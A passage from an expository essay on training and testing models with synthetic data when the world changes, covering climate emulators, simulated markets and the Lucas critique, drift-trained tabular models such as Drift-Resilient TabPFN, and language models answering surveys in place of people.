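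A developer therefore has to choose between two kinds of error. ACE2-ERA5 has realistic hot days but stops warming the land when CO2 is constant. The emulator trained on SHiELD's invented climates can separate the effect of CO2 from that of the sea, but its baseline climate is too hot in places. According to Baxter and colleagues, physical simulators also overestimate the recent warming of the upper tropical atmosphere, on average by a factor of almost two, and some emulators trained on ERA5 come closer to the observed figure.

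Emulators also add errors that are not in their training data. Wet soil cools the air for weeks after rain, and dry soil heats it. The ACE emulators have no variable for soil moisture, and Zhang found that their summer land temperatures lost nearly all connection with earlier ones within 8 days, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. The link between rainfall and evaporation two to four weeks later was only about a fifth as strong as in the training data. Such an emulator could produce plausible temperatures and still underestimate how much a dry spring worsens a summer heatwave. Adding soil moisture to the emulator would probably fix this, but training it on data from a better simulator would not.

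Inherited errors need correction at the source or in the output. Most of SHiELD's excess of hot days comes from average temperatures that are too high over hot land. When Zhang combined ERA5's day-to-day variations with SHiELD's averages, the result had 88 to 109 percent of the excess. Subtracting the known difference in averages should therefore remove most of the problem for the present climate. The same subtraction is right for a world 4 degrees warmer only if SHiELD's error stays the same as the climate warms, which can't be checked because there are no observations of such a world.

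## Trading strategies trained on simulated markets

Climate scientists can use physical laws to calculate what a world 4 degrees warmer would be like, even though they cannot observe one. People who design trading strategies have no such laws and far less data.

A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling. Designers usually test one by applying it to past prices, which they call backtesting. They have only one price history to use, and it is short. *Generating Financial Time Series by Matching Random Convolutional Features* (Mueller, Zozoulenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that eight years of daily trading provides about 2,000 data points. Thirty years provides about 7,500, and *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (Cetingoz and Lehalle, 2025) notes that an investor may need to model thousands of companies with them. The oldest of those years may also have little relevance to the present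 economy.

If a designer tries hundreds of versions of a strategy on one price history, some will do well by luck, so designers run further tests on artificial histories. They also use these histories to estimate rare losses and to train strategies by reinforcement learning, which needs far more data than a few thousand days of real prices provide.

### Two ways to make a price history

The block bootstrap rearranges the real record:

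1. Choose a block length, such as 63 trading days (about three months).
2. Pick a random starting day and copy the returns (daily percentage price changes) of every stock for the next 63 days.
3. Pick another starting day and do the same, allowing days to come up more than once.
4. Join the blocks until the new history is as long as the real one.

Copying whole blocks preserves short-term patterns, such as the tendency of large price moves to follow one another. Copying all stocks together preserves the way they rise and fall as a group. Every day in the new history happened, so no stock has a worse day than its worst on record, although several bad quarters may now come in a row.

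A learned market generator can produce days that never happened. Cetingoz and Lehalle built one for 433 large American companies from 3,020 trading days between 2010 and 2021:

1. Rescale each stock's returns to the same average and variability.
2. Find the factors, which are combinations of stocks that account for most of the shared movement. Cetingoz and Lehalle kept 16, which explained 59 percent of the variance. The largest is roughly the market as a whole.
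3. Sort the factors into three groups with similar behaviour and train a generative adversarial network on each. In such a network, one part turns random numbers into artificial series while another part learns to tell them from real ones.
4. For each stock, fit a simple distribution to the movements that the factors leave unexplained.
5. To generate a history, draw new factor series, convert them into stock returns, add random draws from step 4, and restore each stock's original average and variability.

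The last step gives every generated history the average returns of 2010–2021, whatever the networks have learned.

Adversarial training works poorly on a short record. The record contains only one real future for each stretch of the past, and the part of the network that distinguishes real series from generated ones can memorise it. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by comparing real and generated series through fixed random filters. Their generator also receives the last five days of returns, so it starts from current conditions, but it learned what tends to follow such conditions from the old record.

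### What generated samples can add

Because of the data processing inequality, neither method adds information about today's market. Cetingoz and Lehalle prove a related result about the number of samples. Suppose the true value of some statistic is θ and the generator implies a value of θ + a. As the number of generated days grows, the estimate converges to θ + a. If a user needs an estimate within b of θ and a is at least b, the chance of getting one falls to zero.

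They conclude that generating too much data introduces a bias, and they favour producing about as much as the real record contains. Their proof supports the slightly different claim that, as in the delivery example, generating more samples reduces the random error but leaves the bias a unchanged. The expected squared error of a simple average therefore never rises. A small sample can land within b of the truth only because random noise sometimes cancels the bias. Generating a million days is dangerous because it makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

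Their other theoretical result is that a generator trained to match the overall distribution tends to be least accurate where the portfolio is most sensitive. A standard formula for building a portfolio gives each factor a weight proportional to its expected return divided by its variance. If two factors have the same expected return and variances of 100 and 1, the lower-variance factor gets 100 times the weight, but the generator improves its score most by getting the higher-variance factor right. *Beyond Visual Realism* (2026) describes how, in practice, the resulting series look realistic in plots but fail when people use them to evaluate trading.

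### When good results do not last

Cetingoz and Lehalle then compared the Sharpe ratios of strategies on the training years, on artificial histories, and on real prices from January 2022 to May 2024. The Sharpe ratio is the average annual return divided by its standard deviation (they ignored the interest that cash would have earned). A strategy that earns 10 percent a year with a standard deviation of 20 percent has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

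The simplest portfolio held all 433 stocks in equal amounts. Other strategies bought the fifth of stocks that had done worst over a recent period, to profit if they recovered. Long-short versions also bet against the fifth that had done best, which largely removes the effect of a general rise or fall in the market. The columns for artificial histories show typical values across 100 histories.

| Strategy | Real prices, 2010–2021 | Block bootstrap | Market generator | Real prices, 2022–2024 |
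|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all stocks equally | 1.08 | not reported | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Buy the worst of the past 5 days | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Buy the worst of the past 29 days | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| Long-short, past 5 days | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Long-short, past 45 days | 0.29 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.66 |

The generator reproduced the equal portfolio's Sharpe ratio from the training years almost exactly, which its last step more or less guarantees. In the later period, the portfolio's returns varied about as much as before, but its annual return fell from 19.9 to 6.0 percent.

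For the strategies that only bought stocks, Cetingoz and Lehalle compared each later result with the range that covered 95 percent of the results on the artificial histories. They describe the later results as within the range, but in their published figures 8 of 16 fall just below it, for both the bootstrap and the generator. They treat the difference between the earlier and later results as a sign of how much the market changes.

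Much of that distance could be due to chance, because the later period lasted only 2.4 years, while each artificial history lasted 12. The standard error of the average annual return over T years is the standard deviation of annual returns divided by √T, so the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1/√T. This is 0.29 for 12 years and 0.65 for 2.4 years. If the artificial histories had also lasted 2.4 years, their ranges would be about 2.2 times as wide and would contain all 16 later results.

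The equal portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell by 0.75. By the same calculation, the standard error of the difference between the two periods is √(0.29² + 0.65²), or about 0.71. If the market had not changed, a difference of at least 0.75 in either direction would still appear almost 30% of the time. The eight shortfalls are also not independent evidence of a change, because the strategies held many of the same stocks over the same months.

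However, the market may well have changed. If the true ratio had dropped by 0.75, it would typically take about 17 years of later data for the difference to reach two standard errors, and by then the market could have changed again. Cetingoz and Lehalle illustrate the problem by treating their generator as a market whose true Sharpe ratios they know. With twelve years of its output, their estimate of a long-short strategy's ratio had a standard error of about 0.3, which is often too imprecise to tell a gain from a loss. Reducing the error to 0.1 took 120 years of output.

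The long-short results point to a different fault. A strategy of buying the past five days' losers and betting against the winners had a ratio of 0.75 in the training years and 0.77 afterwards, but only 0.08 in the generated histories. Cetingoz and Lehalle can't rule out that the pattern was luck in the training years. If it was real, the generator failed to reproduce a pattern that still held, and the real data from the training years would have been a better guide than the generated histories.

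### Relations that change when policy changes

So far, the market might have changed for any reason. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), identified a reason that no amount of past data can remove. At the time, economists fitted large statistical models to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Leaving out random shocks, such a model has the form

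next state = F(current state, policy, θ),

where θ stands for numbers that describe how people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from the record, then changed the policy and left θ alone. But people choose their responses partly by what they expect the government to do. If the policy rule changes and they know it, θ changes too. This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

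One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard method for estimating its effect assumed that companies expect any credit to be permanent. If they expect it to disappear soon, they have a reason to buy now, so the credit has a much larger effect. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, after about five years without one, would raise the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. For a credit that comes and goes constantly, the factor was about 7.

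An invented example shows what this does to a simulated market. A share fund trades at 100 when a banking crisis breaks out. If the central bank steps in, the fund will be worth 95, and otherwise 70. The bank has stepped in four times out of five, and investors know this. On news of a crisis they value the fund at

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90,

if we ignore any extra reward they want for the risk. A generator fitted to this record learns that crisis news takes 10 percent off the price.

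The central bank now announces that it will never step in again. A designer tries to account for this by removing the rescues from the simulation. The simulated price still drops to 90 on news of a crisis, then slides to 70 when no rescue comes, so a strategy trained on it learns to sell at 90. But real investors have also heard the announcement, so in the next crisis they immediately value the fund at 70, and nobody will pay 90. A strategy that has borrowed to hold twice its capital in the fund loses 60 percent of that capital, compared with 20 percent if it could have sold at 90.

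In the climate case, the physical laws stay the same, and the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide regardless of what anyone expects. Clark and colleagues could therefore use a physical simulator to calculate combinations of warmth and carbon dioxide that had never occurred. In the crisis example, the fall in price depends on a belief about the central bank, and that belief changed before a model had any new prices to learn from. Trading strategies can also change the market. If many firms train on similar simulated markets and then buy the same stocks, their purchases may remove the pattern they learned.

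Lucas accepted that the problem matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts. Forecasters were already adjusting their models to recent errors and giving old data little weight, as the delivery company could do with its timings. This works while people's habits shift slowly, but a clearly announced change can alter behaviour at once. Economists have also disputed how much the critique explains in practice, including whether it accounts for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

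Lucas's remedy was to model how θ depends on the policy rule. He thought this was feasible when governments announce a rule and people understand it, but not when policy changes follow no stated pattern. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applies this idea to two existing models of the American economy, letting people's expectations respond to each new rule for money growth. In the crisis example, a modeller using this approach would replace the 0.8 with 0 and get the right price of 70. The calculation works because the modeller has specified how investors arrive at a price. A generator fitted only to prices doesn't represent that process separately.

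### Generators that take economic conditions as inputs

A generator can also take economic conditions directly as input. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, trained one on the prices of nine exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) and 46 indicators of the American economy, such as interest rates. A user can change the indicators and generate matching prices, even for combinations of indicators that never occurred.

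Xia and colleagues left the choice of conditions to an adversary, a second learning program that earns its reward when the trading strategy loses money. In each round of practice:

1. The adversary shifts the economic indicators, within a fixed limit.
2. The generator produces market data for the shifted indicators.
3. The strategy, which cannot see the shift, estimates the state of the market from recent data and decides whether to bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out.
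4. Both programs learn from the result. Each trains against an average of the other's past behaviour, which keeps the contest stable.

The training data ended in 2017. Xia and colleagues used 2018–2020 for validation and tested the strategies on 2021–2024, which included the inflation and rapid interest-rate rises of 2022. The table averages their results over the nine funds, and its last column shows the largest fall from a peak.

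| Approach | Annual return (%) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the fund and hold it | −0.2 | 0.10 | 36 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 9.7 | 0.97 | 25 |
| Adversary without a generator | 8.9 | 0.89 | 21 |
| Generator with random changes to the indicators | 12.0 | 1.16 | 23 |
| Generator with an adversary | 16.5 | 1.44 | 18 |

Both strategies in the last two rows trained on generated data under altered conditions, but one faced random changes and the other faced changes an adversary chose to hurt it. The adversary's changes gave a higher Sharpe ratio for all nine funds, though the gain was at most 0.08 for three of them. Without the generator, the adversary could only distort the strategy's inputs, and the strategy became too cautious to earn much.

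The results for the nine funds all cover the same four years, so they are closer to one test than nine. Over four years, a single Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.5. The error in comparing two strategies on the same fund is probably smaller, because both are exposed to the same price movements. Still, good performance in 2022 doesn't guarantee good performance in the next unusual year.

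The method can create conditions that are absent from the historical record, but it learns how the market reacts from that record. In the crisis example, the adversary could make crises more frequent or combine them with high inflation. Each crisis would still lower the price by about 10 percent, because the generator was trained only on the behavior of investors who expected a rescue. If the adversary were allowed to make large enough changes, it might produce a 30 percent fall in some other way, and training on that fall could protect the strategy even though the simulated cause was wrong. But the generator is least reliable when the indicators are far from anything in its training data. Xia and colleagues judged its output by how closely it matched correlations and other patterns in real history, which cannot test its response to new conditions.

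A simulator that models individual traders could let them revise their expectations after an announcement, so it could in principle produce a new reaction as well as new conditions. Xia and colleagues object that such simulators depend on assumptions about how traders behave. For example, the designer would have to know that investors believe the central bank.

### Artificial series with known breaks

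Some artificial markets are designed to test whether a strategy or forecasting program detects change. Real prices are poor for this because nobody knows exactly when one regime ended and the next began, and different definitions give different answers. One rule in *FinRegimeBench* (Han and Qu, 2026) sorts days into three regimes by the VIX, a measure of the volatility that investors expect. Another uses official American recessions, and under that rule the whole evaluation period was a single regime. Han and Qu also tested neural networks that learn the structure of market data without regime labels. For some of these networks, grouping days by what the network had learned identified regimes slightly better on average than grouping them by simple measures of volatility and correlation, but the advantage did not persist from one period to another.

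Suárez-Cetrulo, Cervantes and Quintana (2025), in *ProteuS*, solve the dating problem by building the breaks themselves. They took four funds, which hold American shares, fixed-income securities, property and foreign bonds, and fitted a statistical model to each one's five-minute price changes. Each model describes how a price change depends on earlier ones and how calm and turbulent spells follow one another. A long artificial series then switches between the four models every 5,000 steps. During a switch, each new return is

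(1 − w) × old model's return + w × new model's return,

where w rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, over 100 steps for an abrupt change and 1,000 for a gradual one. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues produced 30 series of 1.5 million steps, each with 300 changes at known times. A tester can therefore measure how long a program takes to notice a change and whether its accuracy recovers. They have not yet reported such tests.

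The four states in the series overlap, and a standard clustering method could not recover them. Some early series developed explosive price trends, so Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues chose funds whose average return was close to zero.

ProteuS only recombines old regimes. All four models come from the first 1,000 five-minute prices of January 2020, about 13 trading days, so its regimes represent different kinds of fund over the same few weeks. None covers the crash of March 2020. Each state also returns dozens of times, which favours programs that store old states and recognise them, like the walker that kept a varied selection of experience while its motors alternated. Because the changes come at the same steps in all 30 series, a program tuned on one could learn when they occur. Varying the dates of the changes and keeping one of the four states out of the tuning data would at least test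 how a program responds to a new state.

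## Training on simulated worlds that change

ProteuS adds breaks to artificial price series to test forecasting programs. Developers can also use simulated change for training, by generating millions of small worlds that each change in their own way. The model sees the early part of each world and has to predict the later part, so it learns how to follow a change. The worry about synthetic data starts from the premise that the data reproduces a past state of the real world, which none of these simulated worlds does.

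Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, applied this idea to tables of data, such as patient records.

### How Drift-Resilient TabPFN works

TabPFN is a neural network that receives a whole table with the correct answers for only some rows. It predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without changing its weights. Its developers trained it beforehand on millions of synthetic tables, so it has learned a general way of making predictions from a table. Helli and colleagues kept this design but changed the synthetic tables.

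Each table comes from a structural causal model. This is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from its direct causes and some random noise:

z_i = f_i(direct causes of z_i, ε_i).

No variable can be its own cause, even indirectly, so a computer can calculate them one after another. Suppose, for example, that doctors give sicker patients more of an antibiotic, and that recovery time depends on both the illness and the dose:

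dose = a × severity + noise

recovery time = b × severity − w × dose + noise

If resistance to the antibiotic spreads, w falls. Suppose 100 milligrams shortened an infection by 10 hours in year 0, 9 in year 1, 8 in year 2 and 7 in year 3. A model that pools the four years equally would estimate 8.5 hours, and one that uses only the latest year would estimate 7. If the decline continues at the same rate, the correct estimate for year 5 is 5 hours.

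Helli and colleagues generate such models at random, with no particular subject in mind:

1. Draw a random set of variables, the links between them and a strength for each link. Make some variables the columns of the table and another the answer to predict.
2. Divide the table's history into periods and decide how many rows each period has.
3. Choose a few links to change. A second random causal model takes the period as its input and calculates how far each chosen link's strength moves. Several links can therefore change together, and not only in straight lines.
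4. Generate the rows for each period with that period's link strengths.
5. Give the network the earlier periods with their answers and the later periods without them. Adjust its weights to improve its predictions for the later periods.
6. Repeat with new tables, about 31 million in all.

The columns, the answer and the changing links occupy random positions in the causal model, so the simulated tables include both covariate shift and concept drift. A user then gives the trained network a real table with a period marked for each row, and the network predicts answers for later periods without further training.

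This training pushes the network towards giving, in effect, an average of the predictions from all the simulated worlds that could have produced the labelled rows, with more weight on worlds that fit those rows better. If the records show the antibiotic's effect falling from 10 hours to 7, it will keep falling in many of the worlds that fit, so the prediction for year 5 should be below 7. How far below depends on how common steady declines are among the simulated worlds.

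The data processing inequality still holds. All the information about this antibiotic comes from the dated patient records. The synthetic tables supply only an assumption about how links tend to change, much as the delivery company could use a rule about rush-hour traffic. If that assumption is badly wrong for antibiotics, the prediction probably will be too.

Robot developers use the same idea when they randomise a simulator's physics. The simulator draws new values for friction, weight and motor strength in each practice run, and a policy that remembers its recent movements can learn to infer the current conditions from those movements. Yang's walker had to relearn to walk when its motors lost half their strength, but a walker that had practised with motors of many strengths might only have needed to recognise the change. A policy without this memory has to learn one way of walking that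 works tolerably in all conditions.

### Results on artificial and real tables

Helli and colleagues tested the network on 18 datasets, 8 artificial and 10 real. They split each dataset at randomly chosen dates and tested predictions for the periods after the split. They compared the network with the original TabPFN, three widely used methods based on decision trees, and several neural-network methods, some of them designed for data that change over time. They tried most of these methods with three versions of the data from before the split: all rows with dates, all rows without dates, and only the rows from the latest period.

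The table shows the results for the later periods. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Datasets | Measure | Best other method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| Artificial | ROC AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
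| Artificial | Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Real | Accuracy | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Real | ROC AUC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real | Calibration error | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Across all 18 datasets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN had an accuracy of 0.744, against 0.688 for the strongest competitor, and a ROC AUC of 0.832, against 0.786. Most of this gain came from the artificial datasets. On real data, ROC AUC improved by an amount well within the margin of error. Accuracy improved by 2.4 percentage points, and the model's confidence was noticeably better calibrated.

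Helli and colleagues attribute the difference to the artificial datasets changing more on average and to real changes being more complicated and harder to extrapolate. Results for the original TabPFN fit the first reason, since old rows were still useful in the real datasets. Using only the latest period instead of all the undated rows raised its F1 score (another measure of correct classification) from 0.467 to 0.574 on the artificial datasets but lowered it from 0.668 to 0.637 on the real ones.

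In one artificial task with regular change, the network had to tell apart moving clusters of points. It received data from four periods and had to predict the next three. It kept moving its boundary between the clusters over those three periods, and its confidence fell the further ahead it predicted. The original TabPFN mostly left its boundary where it was.

### Later work on simulated drift

Developers now commonly train tabular foundation models on synthetic tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such model, TabFM, whose developers used hundreds of millions of these tables. There is still little evidence that adding drift to synthetic tables helps.

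*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compared the original TabPFN with the drift-resilient version on datasets where the test data differ from the training data. Every shift that harmed the original also harmed the drift-resilient version. The comparison recorded only whether a shift did harm, so it could have missed a partial improvement. On several image datasets, training on simulated drift reduced accuracy. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so the shift is from one style of picture to another. A network trained on data whose relationships change over time may fit a trend where there is none.

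In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the synthetic tables by training the same small network on 40,000 tables from each of several generators. Some generators added shifts between the labelled rows and the rows to predict, including regime changes and columns that predict the answer well only in the labelled rows. The basic generator used one kind of relation per table, and the richer one could combine several. The table gives the average ROC AUC on two collections of real datasets.

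| Generator | TabArena, no shifts | TabArena, shifts added | OpenML-CC18, no shifts | OpenML-CC18, shifts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.741 | 0.781 |
| Richer | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

Simulated shifts helped the network that trained on basic tables but hurt the one that trained on richer tables. Varying the relations themselves had a larger effect than the shifts did in either case. Neither collection tests predictions about a later period, so these scores mainly show how much simulated shifts help or hurt when nothing in particular has changed. The 40,000 tables may also have been too few for the network to learn each kind well.

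Barboza and colleagues, who built the CaDrift simulator, point out that Helli and colleagues' method for simulating tables does not make each row depend on the one before, as successive rows often do in real records. They suggest training such networks on CaDrift's output but have not tried it. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that nobody can inspect or edit the network's learned assumptions for a particular column. For example, a hospital that knows resistance to one antibiotic is about to rise sharply cannot directly add that knowledge to the network.

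The CaDrift experiments also show how much a network's accuracy depends on which labelled rows it receives. Barboza and colleagues gave the original TabPFN the latest 1,000 rows of several artificial data streams. In three of them, the rules changed about every 500 rows, so those 1,000 rows often mixed examples from two regimes. On these streams, TabPFN's accuracy was 69, 67 and 75 percent, compared with 88, 74 and 85 percent for an adaptive method based on decision trees. On three more complex streams, TabPFN did best. Fewer rows would have helped after each change, but users rarely know in advance how long a regime will last.

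### Past examples that resemble the next month

A different approach is to predict what the next period's data will look like and select past examples to match. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, built a system that learns to make this selection. For stock prices, it works as follows:

1. Take a past month, such as January 2011, and the two years of data before it.
2. Give each of the earlier examples a probability of selection, based on how closely its period resembles a series of more recent periods.
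3. Fit a simple linear model to the examples, weighted by these probabilities.
4. Measure the model's error in January 2011, and adjust the way DDG-DA sets the probabilities so as to reduce that error.
5. Repeat with later months up to the end of 2015, then use the trained system on data from 2016 to 2020.

The result is a new mixture of recorded data, as in a block bootstrap, although Li, Yang and colleagues call it generated data. They compared this mixture with equal weights and with weights that decline exponentially with age. The table shows results for LightGBM, a forecasting method based on decision trees. The stock returns are relative to a Chinese share index, and lower errors are better.

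| Weights on past data | Stocks, annual excess return (%) | Electricity demand, relative error | Sunlight, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17.5 | 0.188 | 21.8 |
| Declining with age | 18.5 | 0.184 | 21.7 |
| DDG-DA | 25.7 | 0.162 | 18.8 |

For stocks, DDG-DA beat exponential weights by 7.1 percentage points a year with LightGBM, but by only 0.2 to 2.9 points with the six other forecasting methods. It also did better with all seven methods for electricity and sunlight, which is plausible because both follow daily and yearly cycles. During the Chinese market crash of early 2016, it gave more weight to earlier periods of falling prices rather than simply to the newest data.

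DDG-DA did not perform well or consistently on four artificial datasets where the relation between inputs and output changed abruptly and at random, so that earlier data gave no indication of the next relation. Even when changes are regular, DDG-DA can only reweight past data. Any mixture of the four years of antibiotic records gives an effect between 7 and 10 hours, so DDG-DA cannot produce the 5 hours expected in year 5. Drift-Resilient TabPFN can predict a value outside the observed range, which makes it more accurate if the trend continues but less accurate if the trend stops.

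### Artificial series that change regime

A developer can also add simulated change to the training data for a single forecasting task. *Does Synthetic Data Help?* (Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson, 2026) tested this in 4,218 training runs with five forecasting models and seven real datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. In the main experiment, adding synthetic series to a full set of real data made forecasts worse in 67 percent of trials.

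They also tested four kinds of synthetic series separately, each time adding as much synthetic data as real data. The most harmful kind switches at random among two to four regimes, each with its own average and pattern of movement. It increased the squared error by 17.0 percent on average. The increase was 16.7 percent for series with sudden bursts of volatility, 12.5 percent for series in which past values have a long-lasting influence, and 10.5 percent for series with regular seasons and smooth trends.

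This is evidence against adding regime changes indiscriminately, but the experiment didn't test whether simulated changes help a model cope with real ones. Cazaux and colleagues chose standard forecasting datasets with stable seasonal patterns and no marked regime changes, so their models had to learn about switches that didn't appear in those datasets. The researchers suggest that the ranking could reverse for financial data.

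The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. In the main experiment, with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, error rose by 19.2 percent for the simplest model but fell by 1.6 and 2.3 percent for two models that can learn from several related series together.

Mixing synthetic series into one dataset also differs from what Helli and colleagues did. A model trained for a single task has to find one set of weights that suits both real and synthetic series. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was trained on millions of separate tables, each with its own labelled rows, so it could learn to infer the kind of change from those rows. Large forecasting models work in a similar way. Cazaux and colleagues cite a version of Amazon's Chronos-2 that was trained only on synthetic series and remained competitive with the version that used real ones.

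### How much the past reveals

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, raised a more general objection, that past data may not reveal enough about the future for any such method to work. They updated models period by period on tasks such as predicting news text, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images, then tried to improve the models' performance on later data without seeing any of it. One method averaged the weights of past models. Another continued the latest movement of the weights:

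θ_future = θ_now + α(θ_now − θ_previous),

where θ stands for a model's weights and α sets how far to continue. No method consistently beat the most recent model. Even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose the best α for summarising news, it was often below one and sometimes negative, which means that a step backwards would have worked better.

This experiment extrapolated the weights of trained models and did not involve simulated change. Weights are hard to extrapolate because two networks with quite different weights can behave identically, so a trend in the data could fail to produce a simple trend in the weights. But Madaan and colleagues also argue that, whatever the method, the future can differ from the past in any way unless one assumes something about how the world changes. They conclude that researchers should state such assumptions openly. The random causal models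 used to train Drift-Resilient TabPFN are one such assumption, although it is hard to tell how well they match a given hospital.

In the changing networks that came up alongside the delivery example, past observations corrected little of the error in how often each link appears, although knowing the current frequencies removed 60 percent of it. Li, Guo and colleagues explain this gap with a theorem. Let q be the current probability that a particular link is present, and let q̂ be any estimate based on earlier observations of the network. Then

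E[(q − q̂)²] ≥ E[Var(q | past)],

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about q that remains when one knows everything observed so far. The best estimate is the average value of q given the past, and nothing that uses only the past can do better.

The theorem assumes very little about how the network changes. Its one important condition is that the estimate uses only past observations of the network itself. If those observations determine the current q, the right-hand side is zero and the theorem does not rule out correction. The claim that correction is impossible therefore depends on how unpredictable real networks are. In the email network that Li, Guo and colleagues studied most closely, link frequencies changed by an average of 0.069 from one time window to the next, compared with a total uncorrected error of 0.102.

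A second theorem gives the conditions under which extrapolating a trend helps. Suppose q changes by a random step each period, with average μ and variance v, and ρ is the correlation between one step and the next. Assume these three numbers stay constant. Keeping the latest value gives an expected squared error of v + μ². Repeating the latest step gives 2v(1 − ρ). Extrapolation is therefore better only if

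μ² > v(1 − 2ρ).

The same formula applies to the antibiotic. Its effect falls by an average of 1 hour a year, so μ = −1. Suppose the yearly steps are uncorrelated and vary around that average with a standard deviation of half an hour. The typical error one year ahead is then 1.1 hours if we keep the latest value and 0.7 hours if we extrapolate. If the standard deviation is 2 hours instead, the errors are 2.2 and 2.8 hours, so extrapolating makes the prediction worse even though the trend is real.

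The networks did not meet this condition. There was almost no trend, and ρ was between −0.29 and −0.11, so decreases tended to follow increases. Extrapolation gave errors 1.27 to 1.51 times as large as those from keeping the latest value. A linear forecast from the previous step could exploit the reversals, but it would reduce the squared error by only a fraction ρ², or at most about 8 percent.

Li, Guo and colleagues report that the best real correction achieved 5.7 percent of the possible improvement, but this figure may be too low. In another of their comparisons, the same kind of correction reduced the error from 0.102 to 0.088, and perfect knowledge would have reduced it to 0.047, so the correction achieved about 25 percent of the possible improvement. Most of the error remained in either case. Adjusting the whole model with 200 further training steps on recent data did less well, with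 an error of 0.097.

### When simulated change helps

The first theorem's lower limit on error also applies to Drift-Resilient TabPFN, because the model uses only past rows. The best possible estimate in that theorem is the average given the past, which the model learns to approximate for its simulated worlds. If real change resembles the simulated kind and recent labelled examples show its course, the model can come close to the limit, and the limit itself may be low. Steadily spreading resistance could meet both conditions. In the networks that Li, Guo and colleagues studied, the limit appears to be high, so even an ideal simulation of how those networks change would leave much of the error.

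The second condition fails when the central bank announces an end to rescues, because the market's reaction to a crisis changes at once but no recent prices show the new reaction. A simulated world could prepare a strategy for this only if the announcement were one of its inputs. Li, Guo and colleagues likewise recommend using information from outside the data stream, such as calendars and announcements, though their theorem does not cover such information.

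They also recommend making models less confident about events that were rare in training. In the email network, one possible link appeared 0.14 percent of the time during the training period and 18.5 percent afterwards. The model had learned to treat it as almost impossible. As training continued, prediction loss on the training period fell by a factor of 7.8, while loss on the next period rose by a factor of 3.4.

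Reducing confidence may be the more dependable benefit of simulated change. On real tables, Drift-Resilient TabPFN barely improved the ranking of cases, but it lowered the calibration error by about a quarter. Madaan and colleagues got a similar result with a much simpler method. They slightly shrank all the weights of the latest model, which makes it less confident, and this improved later predictions of news text and summaries, though not of papers or images. A doctor can use a prediction that becomes less certain with each year since the last patient record, even if the model can't predict whether resistance will rise or fall.

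Developers can test whether simulated change helps with their own data by holding out the latest period and comparing how well the drift-trained model and one that uses only recent examples predict it. They should repeat this for several past dates, since a single period may happen to continue a trend. The test covers only the kinds of change already in their records, so it would not show how either model would perform after the first sudden break.

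## Simulated survey answers and chatbots that learn from their users

A hospital with an outdated model still collects new patient records, so it will eventually see the predictions fail. Some opinion researchers could lose that safeguard because they use synthetic data in place of the observations that would reveal a change. Interviews are expensive, and people increasingly refuse them. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) reports that response rates to telephone surveys fell from over 35 percent in the 1990s to 6 percent in 2018.

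A language model can answer survey questions in place of people. The researcher describes a person in the prompt (a woman of 45 who rents a flat in Leeds, say), asks the question, and repeats this with other descriptions until the invented respondents match the population. A quicker method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Either way, the model generates the synthetic data, and what it has learned about public opinion comes from its training data.

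### A survey after the knowledge cutoff

Few studies compare simulated answers with dated waves of a real survey. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) is the most informative one about a sudden change. It compares GPT-3.5's answers with a quarterly Bank of England survey that asks British households how much they think prices have risen and how much they expect them to rise. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, just before inflation surged, so the model had no information about the surge.

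Anesti and colleagues described the real survey respondents of February 2023 to GPT-3.5 and had it answer as each of them. They did this once without price information and once with a prompt that included recent price increases, such as 17 percent for food and 88 percent for energy. The table shows the average answers in percent.

| Question | People | GPT-3.5 without prices | GPT-3.5 with prices |
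|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6 | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| Expected inflation over the next year | 5.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Expected inflation in five years | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

Official inflation was 9.2 percent. Without current prices, the model's answer was close to 2.6 percent, the average from 1989 to September 2021. Adding current prices to the prompt largely corrected this, much as giving a teacher model a document corrects its facts. But it made the five-year answers worse, because the model's expectations rose too far while people expected most of the inflation to pass. The prompt included the new prices but not how people had reacted to them, which the Bank knew only from its survey.

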